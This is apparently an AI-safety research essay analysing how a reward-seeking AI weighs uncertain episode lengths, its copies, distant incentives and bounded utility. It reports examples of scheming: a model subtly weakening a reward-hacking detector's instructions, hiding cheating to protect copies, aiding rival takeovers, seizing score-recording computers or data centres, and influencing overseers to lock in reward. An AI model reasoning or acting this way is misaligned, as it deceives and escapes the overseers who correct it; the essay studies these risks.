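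Some models may not accept either approach. Redwood Research notes that if developers don't train a model during deployment, it is unclear what seeking reward there would mean. A model with striking evidence that no reward exists might act as though it were in training, fall back on other motives, or start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by defining reward-seeking broadly enough that a monitor watching a deployed model counts as a grader. Under that definition, a deployed model could have something to gain even if it were certain that its training was over.

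### Which rewards count as the agent's own

A model can know exactly where it is and how the developers calculate rewards, and still have more than one answer to which rewards it should pursue. Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, compare an AI that wants only the reward that will reinforce its current action with one that wants reward for a larger "self". That self could include every copy running on the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves).

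Woodruff and Mallen give several reasons why a model might identify with all of its copies rather than with a single conversation. The text it learns from tends to describe an AI as one individual with a name, even if thousands of copies are running. Developers may also train a model to have a consistent character before most of its reinforcement learning. But Woodruff and Mallen also report that Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which is some evidence that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

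A model that wants only its current reward can act differently today from one that wants reward for all its copies. Suppose developers ask a model to confess any cheating in the job it has just finished, and reward an honest confession separately. The first kind of model confesses, because the reward for the earlier job no longer matters to it. The second kind may keep quiet, because a confession would help the developers block the trick and later copies would earn less.

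Woodruff and Mallen describe one transcript that fits this second pattern. Researchers had deliberately produced a model that exploits flaws in its scoring, and they asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such behavior. The model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the instructions, although nobody was going to use the program on that episode. Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence because the researchers had built the model to misbehave in this way.

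A model might care about every copy of itself and still have a short horizon, caring only about what happens to those copies today. Woodruff and Mallen think such a model would not resist developers who were changing its motives, because the effects of the change would come too late to matter to it.

How far the argument about long episodes applies here depends on what the agent is unsure about. If it wants whatever reward training will assign to its current action, there is a fact about which later events affect that reward, and the agent can assign probabilities to the possibilities. An agent that thinks there is a 98% chance that it shares its reward with ten steps and a 2% chance that it shares it with 10,000 should value Invest at 20.98 points, just as it would if it were unsure of the episode's length.

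But an agent may know all the facts about training and still be unsure whether to care about its other copies, and no observation could settle that question. To use expected value, it would have to measure its own points and other copies' points on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the answer. A 1% chance that a million copies matter outweighs everything else if each copy's points count in full, but it has very little weight if the agent divides a fixed amount of concern among whatever it counts. The derivation of the threshold doesn't determine which scale to use, so an agent that acts as if its self is large has made an extra assumption about value.

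### Rewards from far away

An agent's reward may also depend on people or AIs unconnected to its developers. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Mallen asks whether such outsiders could influence a reward-seeking AI by promising to reinforce its actions long afterwards, or by committing to run many copies of it in simulated deployments where different behavior earns reward. A rival country might make such a promise, hoping the AI will help it against the developers.

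The main concern in the essay is that developers can control the rewards in their own training and deployment fairly tightly, but can't prevent anyone else from offering the AI competing rewards. An AI that wanted only reward and responded to such offers might undermine its developers and hide that it was doing so, as a schemer would, even if the developers' own training had no flaw.

The rival doesn't need to contact the AI. Redwood Research argues that whoever ends up in power will probably spend something on rewarding AIs that helped them, because this would be very cheap. An AI that foresees this could act on the expected reward. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain, and thinks an AI would be most likely to notice the possibility in a high-stakes situation, where many parties would have an interest in its decision.

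A promise of later reward extends the consequences of an episode without adding any steps to it. The reward for a ten-step episode might not be final for twenty years if someone can go back and change it. An AI that wants its final reward, however late it comes, therefore faces factual uncertainty about scope, and stakes-weighting applies. If the AI loses 0.1 point now by helping the rival and would gain 10 points later, it should help when it thinks the chance of receiving those points is above about 1%. An AI that cares only about the near future in calendar time would ignore the offer.

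Carlsmith raised the possibility that an AI with only short-term goals might still help with a takeover because it believes it may be in a simulation. The simulation would be run by a future AI that has already taken over the world and designed it to reward the short-term AI for helping. If the belief is true, the reward arrives at once, so the short-term AI has a reason to help even if it doesn't care about the future at all. This has the same structure as the button example, with "I am in a simulation" in place of "I am past step 1,000".

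Carlsmith offers the case only as a speculative possibility, and there are good reasons to give it little weight. One is that the AI's probability of being in a simulation depends heavily on how it reasons about copies of itself, and philosophers disagree about the right method. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will run 999 simulated copies of an AI, and otherwise only the original will exist. If the AI gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more copies of it, it will conclude that it is about 91% likely to be simulated. If it first gives the simulation a 1% chance and then asks which copy it is, it will put the probability at just under 1%. With a threshold of 10% for this probability, the AI would help with the takeover under one method and refuse under the other.

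The AI also has no way to know what its simulators want. A future AI that took over might run simulations that reward helping with a takeover, but people who kept control might run simulations that reward loyalty to developers. Only the difference between the expected rewards affects the AI's decision, so they cancel out if the AI considers both kinds of simulation equally likely and their rewards equally large.

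*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* adds that the pressures that shaped the AI's thinking were all local. A model that gave up reward in training for the sake of an imagined simulator would have scored worse than one that didn't, so training would have tended to remove the habit. This protects against distant incentives only where they conflict with the developers' rewards. The essay predicts that distant incentives will mostly avoid such conflicts, and that an AI might follow them only when its immediate incentives are relatively weak. Training would then have had little opportunity to remove the tendency.

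## How the prior over episode lengths changes the result

An obvious reply to the argument is that very long episodes are too improbable to matter. Whether this is right depends on the agent's prior over horizons, the probabilities it gives to each possible length before it has further evidence. As long as Invest pays 0.1 point per step, the reply succeeds if the expected length under that prior is less than 100 steps. (An agent could also ignore improbable lengths altogether, but that would change how it decides, not what it believes.)

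### Thin tails and heavy tails

Suppose the episode has a 5% chance of ending after each step. Its expected length is 20 steps, so Invest is worth 2 points and Take is much better. This prior has a thin tail, meaning that the probabilities of very long episodes fall much faster than their stakes rise. The chance of more than 100 steps is about 0.6%, and the chance of more than 1,000 is less than one in 10²². If the chance of ending is the same after every step, Invest is better only when that chance is below 1%.

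Suppose instead that the prior has a heavy tail, with the probability of each length T proportional to T^(−1.5). A length ten times greater is about 32 times less likely, but there are ten times as many lengths of roughly that size, so as a group they are only about three times less likely. Their stakes are about ten times larger. Each tenfold increase in length therefore adds more to the value of Invest than the one before, and the expected length is infinite.

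No real episode goes on forever, so the agent might rule out every length above some maximum N. The expected length is then

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\sum_{T=1}^{N}T^{-0.5}}{\sum_{T=1}^{N}T^{-1.5}}\approx\frac{2\sqrt{N}-1.46}{2.61-2/\sqrt{N}}$$

The expected length passes 100 when N is about 17,000, and the agent chooses Invest for any larger N. At that N, more than half of its episodes would end within two steps, and only about 7% would last longer than 100. Episodes of more than 1,000 steps have a total probability of less than 2%, but they contribute about three quarters of the expected length. If the agent didn't rule out longer episodes beforehand and a timer instead stopped every episode that reached step N, an N of about 4,300 would be enough for it to choose Invest.

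| Prior over lengths | Expected length | Value of Invest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of ending after each step | 20 | 2 | Take |
| T^(−1.5), nothing above 1,000 steps | 24 | 2.4 | Take |
| T^(−1.5), nothing above a million steps | 766 | 76.6 | Invest |
| T^(−1.5), no maximum | infinite | infinite | Invest |
| T^(−2), nothing above a billion steps | 13 | 1.3 | Take |
| T^(−2), no maximum | infinite | infinite | Invest |

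The last two rows show that an infinite expected length can be less alarming than it sounds. With probabilities proportional to T^(−2), the agent would choose Invest only if the maximum length were at least about 10⁷¹ steps, so an agent that accepts any physically realistic limit will choose Take. With T^(−1.5), a limit of a few thousand or tens of thousands of steps is enough for the agent to choose Invest, and an AI agent could plausibly run for that many.

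### An unknown stopping rate

A heavy tail may seem a strange thing for an agent to believe in, but it can result from simple ignorance. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of stopping is the same at every step but has no idea what it is, and so considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the chance is q, the episode lasts more than t steps with probability (1 − q)^t. Averaging over the possible values of q gives

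$$P(T>t)=\int_0^1(1-q)^t\,dq=\frac{1}{t+1}$$

The expected length is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The tail is heavy because q is unknown; any fixed value of q above zero would give a thin tail.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the calculation to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn without knowing how many were black. The calculation explains one form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. The longer an episode continues, the more evidence the agent has that the chance of stopping is low, even though the chance itself doesn't change.

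At the first step, the agent can mostly ignore this tail. If a timer stops every episode at a million steps, the expected length is only about 14, and Invest is worth 1.4 points. But after n steps, the episode is more likely to last at least t more steps than it was at the start. An agent that has just completed n steps has an even chance of completing roughly n more, and without a timer its expected remaining length is still infinite. Even with a 10,000-step timer, an agent first offered the choice after 15 steps expects about 104 more and should choose Invest.

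Ord also notes that the heavy tail disappears if the agent is certain that the stopping rate is above some minimum. If it is certain that the chance of stopping is at least 1% per step, it never expects more than 100 further steps, however many it has completed, and Invest never beats Take. But a minimum of 0.1% is too low to rule out Invest. An agent that considers every value above 0.1% equally likely would choose Invest if it first received the offer after about 33 steps.

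The chance of stopping might also rise as the episode goes on, for example because the agent is using up its budget. If it rises in proportion to time but the agent doesn't know how steeply, the probability that the episode lasts t steps eventually falls like 1/t². That makes the expected length finite, though the tail is still much heavier than with a constant, known rate. Ord finds that the heavy tail disappears if the rate of stopping rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in old age.

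Uncertainty about the stopping rate can determine the agent's action even without a heavy tail. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the chance of stopping is 5% per step, but gives a 1% probability to its being only 0.01%. The expected length is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 119.8 steps, so it chooses Invest. If the episode were still running after about 90 steps, the agent would consider the two rates equally likely. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) describes a similar effect in economics, due to Martin Weitzman. Someone unsure which constant discount rate is correct should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate they consider possible, because the higher rates contribute almost nothing to the average discount factor by then.

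### Payoffs that compound

Even an agent that knows the stopping rate can have reason to plan for unlikely lengths if the rewards from investing grow over time. Suppose Invest still yields 0.1 point at the first step, but each later reward is 6% larger than the one before. The agent has a 95% chance of surviving each step, so the expected reward grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 per step. Because this growth never stops, the expected total is infinite, even though the expected length is only 20 steps.

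The effect begins at lower growth rates. If payments grow by 4% per step, Invest is worth about 8.3 points, less than Take. Invest overtakes Take at about 4.2% growth and is worth 40 points at 5%. Its value becomes infinite at about 5.3%, where the survival chance times the growth factor reaches 1.

The agent's choice at 6% doesn't depend on extremely long episodes. Invest is worth more than 10 points even counting only the first 77 steps, although the agent has just a 2% chance of getting that far. Growth this fast can't last, since a payment that grows by 6% per step is over 300 times its original size after 100 steps, but it may last long enough to matter in some cases. Payoffs might compound for a while for an AI agent that uses rented computers to earn money for more computers, but probably not for one that prepares a single set of tools.

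### Penalizing large stakes

If the problem is that stakes grow faster than probabilities shrink, an agent could respond by assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses with larger stakes. The best-known proposal of this kind is a response to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives. The number of lives can be large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however unlikely the stranger is to be honest.

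In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the example, discusses a reply by the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can each decide the fate of N others, so a randomly chosen person has at most about a 1/N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty. The probability shrinks in proportion to the stakes, so a promise to save more lives no longer makes the offer more attractive.

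The same reasoning can apply to an agent that affects only its own later rewards. A 10,000-step episode has one first step, from which the agent can influence all the others. If the agent regards itself as a random sample from the steps of its episode, the probability of finding itself at the first is 1/T. On noticing that it is at the first step, it should therefore divide the probability of each length by T and rescale the results to add up to 1. Its new expected length is

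$$\mathbb{E}'[T]=\frac{\sum_T T\times P(T)/T}{\sum_T P(T)/T}=\frac{1}{\sum_T P(T)/T}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the original lengths, which depends mainly on the short ones. With a 2% chance of 10,000 steps and a 98% chance of ten, the ordinary mean is 209.8 and the harmonic mean is about 10.2. The value of Invest falls from 20.98 points to 1.02, so the agent chooses Take. Under T^(−1.5), the expected length is infinite, but the harmonic mean is less than two steps.

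Changing the prior by dividing each probability by T leads the agent to the same choices as keeping the original prior and scoring average reward per step, so the threshold for Invest is again about 90%.

An agent probably should not apply the penalty. Imagine 100,000 episodes, of which 2,000 are long. At the first step of each, an agent that applied the penalty would put the probability of a long episode at about 0.002%, and so expect only two long episodes in total. If it bet at those odds, it would lose badly. The penalty might make more sense for an agent with no record of similar episodes, but developers can usually collect one.

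A rival rule, called the self-indication assumption, cancels the penalty exactly. It first gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist, or in this case more steps. This changes the probabilities of a short and a long episode from 98% and 2% to about 5% and 95%. When the agent then learns that it is at the first step, it divides each probability by the number of steps in that episode, which returns them to 98% and 2%. If the agent never learns its position, the two rules still disagree, because the self-indication assumption gives a 95% chance of a long episode and the other rule gives 2%.

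Dividing by T is also a step in a method for predicting how long things will last. Ord explains that the astrophysicist Richard Gott started with a very vague prior, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, and divided by T to account for the chance of observing the thing at its present age. The resulting distribution has a T^(−2) tail, so its mean is still infinite. Dividing by T therefore doesn't guarantee a finite expected episode length if an agent's prior is vague enough.

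Gott's rule gives a thing a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations are flawed and that the rule should apply only where there is no identifiable time scale. An earlier paper by Caves with the same title uses the example of the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993 and, by Gott's rule, had a one in twenty chance of publishing for more than another 2,337 years. The objection is particularly strong for AI episodes because they usually have identifiable time scales, such as the size of the task or a limit on tokens.

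*Pascal's Muggle* describes a further difficulty. If the stranger opens a burning portal in the sky, someone who applies the penalty must still say that the promise is almost certainly false, because a prior probability can be too small for any evidence a person could take in to overcome. But the evidence can still affect what that person should do. Suppose an agent gives an episode of T steps a prior probability of 1/T, and otherwise expects ten steps. The expected gain from Invest is about 0.1 point, however large T is. Evidence that is 90 times more likely if the episode is long would raise the gain to about 9 points, enough to make up for the loss if it is short. A project plan covering several months could easily be that strong. The penalty therefore protects an agent from acting on pure speculation about long episodes, but not from acting on ordinary hints.

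A leverage penalty of 1/T also isn't enough by itself. If an agent gave every length a probability proportional to 1/T, each length would add the same amount to the expected value, so the total would grow without limit. The probabilities also couldn't add up to 1. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second penalty, for complicated hypotheses, which he believes would make the sum finite. He calls the proposal weak and the problem wide open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum essay that defends penalties of this kind, concedes that they would not prevent every long-shot gamble.

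### Priors over every computable world

Penalizing complexity alone can make matters worse. Many theories of ideal reasoning give some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and roughly halve that probability for each extra bit in the program. This penalty is steep for long programs, but a very short program can describe a very long episode. Writing "10^(10^100)" takes only a few more symbols than "10,000".

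De Blanc (2009) proves this observation in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. As programs get longer, the largest number they can output grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, while the lower limits on their probabilities shrink at a computable rate. De Blanc uses such programs to construct environments that fit everything the agent has seen and whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. Infinitely many of these environments contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge to a finite value.

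The proof requires that the agent's utility depend on what it perceives and that a computer could find environments in which that utility exceeds any given level. Total reward meets both conditions if episodes can be arbitrarily long. The result is more damaging than an infinite value for Invest alone, because it covers every policy. Take would also have infinite or undefined expected utility, since some environments would give unlimited reward to an agent that chose it. If both values are infinite, the agent can't choose by comparing them. If utility is unbounded below as well as above, neither action has a defined expected utility.

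De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem, including using a smaller set of environments. Excluding episodes above a maximum length would be an example, provided that no single step could bring unlimited reward. The simplest solution he mentions is a bounded utility function. His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), had shown that in a similar setting a computable utility function gives every choice a finite expected value only if the function is bounded.

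The most studied agent with a complexity-based prior is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives AIXI a horizon to avoid infinite total reward, and calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime works if somebody knows what it is, but people often decide how long to run an agent after seeing how well it performs. Discounting by a constant factor also makes the total finite, but somebody has to choose the time scale that the factor sets.

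Hutter considers two discounts that don't require this choice. One makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, much as a person of 30 might plan for the next 30 years. The other weights each step by how simply its number can be described, so even extremely distant steps can count if their numbers have short descriptions. Hutter prefers the second for theoretical reasons, though it makes the agent's horizon grow faster than any computable function.

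Letting the horizon become infinite can lead to absurd behavior. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for some number of consecutive days can then take the square of that number as holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for ten and rest for 100, and one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the agent's lifetime, the longer it postpones the holiday, so with an infinite lifetime it works forever and gets no reward.

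An agent that is certain its episode will end can still fail in the same way if it is unsure when. Suppose the agent may take only one holiday and considers every constant stopping rate equally likely. If it plans to work for s days first, it can expect roughly ln(1 + s) days of holiday, after allowing for the chance that the episode ends too soon. This number keeps rising with s, so working another day always seems worthwhile, and an agent that always postpones its holiday never receives any reward.

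Hutter leaves open whether the choice of horizon matters much once the horizon is large enough, or is a central problem for any AI system that plans. Replacing total reward with another goal may not avoid the difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide range of utility functions and finds that some have no optimal policy.

### How long real episodes last

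The lengths of actual training runs give some indication of which prior would be reasonable for an AI agent. Engineers who study the efficiency of reinforcement learning often describe these lengths as long-tailed. *LOGIGEN* (2026) finds this pattern in the number of turns, messages and tool calls in its training episodes. In *Heddle* (2026), most runs finish quickly, but the slowest takes more than four times as long as the median. *DARTS* (2026) reports that the longest response to a single prompt can be more than ten times the average length. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times the median length.

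A distribution can be "long-tailed" in this sense and still have a finite expected length. Even with a constant chance of stopping at each step, the longest of eight episodes would average about four times the median, so the ratio in *Heddle* is compatible with a thin tail. The longest of a thousand would average about 7.5 times the mean. Developers normally generate far fewer than a thousand responses to one prompt, so the tenfold ratio in *DARTS* suggests a heavier tail. But that ratio is an extreme case, and even a thin-tailed process would produce some large ratios across many prompts.

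Training also tends to limit episode length. *SortedRL* (2026) gives the example of a maximum of 16,000 tokens per response. If an agent had learned its prior only from episodes with such a limit, its expected episode length would be finite. But that expected length could still be long enough to make preparation worthwhile. As the T^(−1.5) prior shows, a limit of several thousand steps may not be low enough to prevent this.

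Figures from real use suggest something similar. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median was around 45 seconds and hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If the stopping rate were constant and the median the same, the 99.9th percentile would be only about seven and a half minutes.

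The tail is therefore clearly heavier than a constant rate would produce, but the mean may still be finite. A power law through the same median and 99.9th percentile would give probabilities roughly proportional to T^(−2.5), which has a finite mean. However, two points can't establish the shape of a distribution, and a turn in Claude Code isn't necessarily a whole episode. The tail is also changing rapidly, so a model trained on last year's lengths could underestimate this year's.

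How AI agents fail also provides evidence about episode lengths. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis of agents' success at tasks of different lengths. Ord had previously suggested that an agent was equally likely to fail at any point in a task, but Hamilton found that the chance of failure declined as the task continued. If episodes ended only when agents failed, and followed the curve that Hamilton fitted, their mean length would be about 2.8 times the median. An episode with a median length of 20 steps would have a mean of about 55, and Take would still win.

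A different curve fits the data slightly better and has a power-law tail, so its mean can be infinite. Ord stresses that the two curves differ greatly for very short and very long tasks, and that the data can't show which is right at those lengths. This is a general problem for agents that calculate expected lengths because, as Ord notes, when a prior has an infinite mean, the expectation depends entirely on lengths far beyond any observed.

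Some future agents may have no fixed maximum episode length. In August 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was testing an unreleased mode in which its Codex agent would keep working, and create new tasks for itself, until somebody put it to sleep. An agent in such a mode would have good evidence that it might run for a long time but little evidence about when it would stop.

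### Whether opposed hypotheses cancel

A last reply is that long episodes have large stakes but don't favor one action over another. For every long episode in which investing early would help, there may be an equally likely one in which it would do as much harm. The two would cancel out, and the agent's choice would then depend on what is best in a short episode.

Suppose the agent gives a 98% chance to ten steps and a 2% chance to 10,000, but in some of the long episodes its overseers disapprove of early investment and deduct 0.1 point per step instead of adding it. If the two kinds of long episode are equally likely, Invest is worth 0.98 points and the agent chooses Take. The agent chooses Invest only if the favorable kind accounts for more than about 1.45 of the 2 percentage points, so it still chooses Take when the two kinds are only roughly equally likely.

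If the long episodes last a million steps, however, the favorable kind needs a probability of only about 1.0045%, compared with 0.9955% for the unfavorable kind, a relative difference of less than 1%. The longer the episodes, the closer the two probabilities must be for their effects to cancel. Yudkowsky makes this objection to the idea that the stranger in Pascal's mugging might be just as likely to kill people as to save them. The two probabilities don't mathematically have to be equal. Even if they were equal at first, almost any evidence would favor one of them slightly, and a slight difference is enough to decide the choice when the stakes are large enough.

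Exact cancellation is reasonable when an agent has no information that distinguishes the two possibilities, as when it considers how choosing between two identical servers would affect an episode a million steps long. It is less plausible for access to more machines, which would be useful in many kinds of long episodes. But the agent's overseers might discover that it had taken access without permission, and a long episode would give them more time to withdraw their trust. An agent that considered both effects might conclude that restraint was better in long episodes.

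## What bounded utility prevents and what it leaves

De Blanc's simplest remedy for infinite expected values was a bounded utility function, one that cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. A ceiling also limits the stakes of a long episode when every value is finite. Suppose the agent in Take or Invest values points fully up to a total of 100 and gives no value to points beyond that. Invest reaches 100 points after 1,000 steps, so in a long episode it can never be more than 90 points better than Take. In a ten-step episode, it is still 9 points worse. The threshold probability therefore can't fall below 9/(9 + 90), or about 9.1%, even if the long episode would last a billion steps.

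For any ceiling of M points above 10, the lowest possible threshold is

$$\frac{9}{9+(M-10)}=\frac{9}{M-1}$$

A ceiling of 10,000 points lets the threshold fall to about 0.09%, and a ceiling of nine million lets it fall to about one in a million. So an agent with bounded utility may still let a very unlikely long episode decide its action. This depends on how far the ceiling lies above the points at stake in the present choice. An agent that assigns a 2% chance to an episode of 10,000 steps chooses Take if its ceiling is below 451 points and Invest if it is higher. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, similarly observes that in Pascal's mugging, someone whose utility has a high enough ceiling still pays the stranger.

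A utility ceiling also limits the effect of heavy tails. Under the T^(−1.5) prior with no maximum length, Invest had infinite expected value. A ceiling of M points affects Invest exactly as a timer at 10 × M steps would, because later steps add no utility. The agent therefore chooses Take if its ceiling is below about 430 points.

A very low ceiling makes an agent less useful. With a ceiling of 15 points, the threshold is at least 64%, so an agent that thinks it has a 60% chance of a long project will not prepare for it. With a ceiling of 10, it has no reason to prepare even when it is certain the project will be long.

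### Caps, diminishing returns and discounting

The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a hard cap on utility in 1728. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he argued that ten million coins would satisfy every reasonable desire, so twenty million would be worth no more. He knew this was controversial and offered a gentler alternative, in which the value of money is the square root of its amount. Ten years later, Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of the amount.

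The table gives the threshold probability for Invest under these and other measures of value. The short episode always lasts ten steps.

| Measure of value | Long episode of 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | A million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Square root of the total | 24% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Logarithm of the total | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Hard cap at 100 points | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
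| Hard cap at 10,000 points | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Smooth ceiling, 1 − e^(−w/100) | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 14.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The square root and the logarithm have no ceiling, so for both the threshold approaches zero as the long episode gets longer. With the logarithm, this hardly matters, because the long episode would have to last 10¹⁰¹ steps before the threshold fell to 1%. An agent with unbounded logarithmic utility is therefore much harder to sway with long episodes than one whose utility has a ceiling of 10,000 points.

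The smooth ceiling comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that each extra unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. The utility of wealth w is

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where α determines how soon the curve levels off. More wealth is always better, but the total never reaches 1. In Take or Invest, the threshold can't fall below 1 − e^(−9α), which is 8.6% when α is 0.01. With wealth in dollars and the same α, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the $394 becomes $3.94 million. That AI would still turn down the universe, but in Take or Invest its threshold could fall to about 0.0009%. Its ceiling is low compared with the universe and extremely high compared with ten points.

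Discounting also sets a ceiling. If no step can bring more than r points, an agent with discount factor γ can never expect a discounted total above r/(1 − γ). For Invest, this limit is 100 points with a factor of 0.999 and 10,000 with 0.99999, so the thresholds are almost the same as those from hard caps of 100 and 10,000 points.

But discounting reduces the value of rewards according to how distant they are, regardless of how much the agent already has. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would value a million points at the next step almost as much as an agent that doesn't discount. The ceiling that discounting puts on future value also doesn't fall as the agent collects points. After 1,000 steps of Invest, an agent with a hard cap of 100 has nothing left to gain, while the discounting agent still values the rest of a very long episode at nearly 100 points.

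The formula r/(1 − γ) also applies only if the reward per step has a maximum. If rewards grow by 6% per step, a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't shrink them fast enough to limit the total, just as a 5% chance of stopping didn't. Without discounting, a limit on the reward per step doesn't limit the total either. Invest never earns more than 0.1 point per step, but it earns 1,000 points in 10,000 steps. Overseers who score every step between 0 and 1 would also have to limit the number of steps to limit an undiscounted total.

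### Where the count starts and what it includes

Once each extra point is worth less than the one before, the points an agent gets whatever it does no longer cancel out when it compares its options. Suppose the agent already has 50 points when it chooses between Take and Invest, and the long episode would last 10,000 steps.

| Measure of value | Threshold with no points yet | Threshold with 50 points already |
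|---|---|---|
| Total points | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Square root | 7% | 2.4% |
| Logarithm | 33% | 5.4% |
| Hard cap at 100 points | 9.1% | 18% |
| Smooth ceiling, 1 − e^(−w/100) | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The 50 points make the agent with a hard cap more cautious, because they leave it less room below the cap. They make the square-root and logarithmic agents bolder, because losing 9 points matters less to an agent that already has some. Forethought recommends its exponential formula partly because an agent that uses it makes the same choices however many points it already has. The only other kind of agent that does this is one that simply adds up its points.

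That result covers extra points that don't depend on how the episode turns out, whereas a steady 5 points per step adds up to more in a longer episode. In a 10,000-step episode, the agent would come very close to its ceiling whether it chose Take or Invest, so it would have almost nothing to gain from Invest and would choose Take. A ceiling can therefore remove the influence of long episodes for an agent that expects a large steady reward.

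Bounded utility can also let a different unlikely possibility determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent with a hard cap is 99% sure that it has already reached the cap, but thinks there is a 1% chance that its record is wrong and it has no points. If it has reached the cap, nothing it does matters, so it should act as if its record is wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) count gambles of this kind among the drawbacks of bounded theories.

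Whoever sets a ceiling must decide when the count begins and whose points it includes. An agent might count the points from one episode, from its whole deployment, or from every copy of itself. Suppose a square-root agent faces Take or Invest in 1,000 separate episodes, each with a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 steps. If it counts each episode separately, it always chooses Take. If it counts them all together, it chooses Invest, because investing every time earns about 21,000 points on average, with little risk of earning less than the 10,000 it would get from always choosing Take. The agent with the exponential formula chooses Take either way.

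The scale needs a justification as well. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100, or adding 50 to each, changes none of its choices, so a ceiling of 100 has no meaning until someone defines what one point represents. Cramér could appeal to what money can do for a person, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system's reward. Forethought instead considers how an agent would behave on different scales, and warns against a ceiling that is too easy to reach. Under its formula, an AI with α above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

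### Reaching the ceiling and staying there

An agent that can't gain much from a larger total can still gain from a higher chance of reaching its cap. Suppose the cap is 100 points, and the agent has a 90% chance of reaching it by doing its job and a 95% chance by seizing control of the computer that records its score. Seizing the computer is then worth 5 more points in expectation.

Forethought's proposal relies on the same comparison. An AI whose utility is near its upper bound cares about how likely it is to be paid and hardly at all about the amount, so its developers can secure its cooperation with a small payment if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. The paper acknowledges that an extremely powerful AI might be so sure of success that no offer would be enough, and it recommends making deals with weaker systems first.

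An agent may also have to protect the points it already has. Suppose an agent has reached its maximum of 100 points, but its overseers can correct its score until the episode ends, and at each step it has a 0.01% chance of losing all its points. Its expected loss is only 0.1 point over ten more steps, but about 63 points over 10,000. Giving up 1 point now to remove the risk would be worthwhile if the agent thought the 10,000-step episode had more than about a 1.4% chance of happening. The small chance of a long episode therefore determines what the agent does, because a longer episode gives it more time to lose points. And since nothing else can raise its total, it has no better use for its remaining effort than reducing that risk.

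Whether this leads to dangerous behavior depends on how the agent can protect its gains. In a comment on *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley writes that such systems would have a very strong incentive to find ways to "bank" value, or secure it against later disasters. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space. If banking is easy and harmless, the agent has less reason to seize control. But an agent whose score can still be corrected can bank it only by influencing the people or machines that make corrections.

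A satisfied agent may also have other goals. Redwood Research describes an AI that mainly wants influence in the near future and already has about as much as it can get. Any small concern for influence further in the future then affects its behavior more, because it has little left to gain on its main goal. Such an AI might try to take control of its data center to protect its position. If developers cap one of an agent's goals but leave a minor one uncapped, the minor goal can determine the agent's behavior once the main goal reaches its cap.

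### The argument from the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game gives decision theorists a reason to bound utility that doesn't depend on AI. In the game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the player has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than $4. Under a heavy-tailed prior with no maximum length, Invest is the same kind of gamble, because its average total is infinite even though every possible total is finite.

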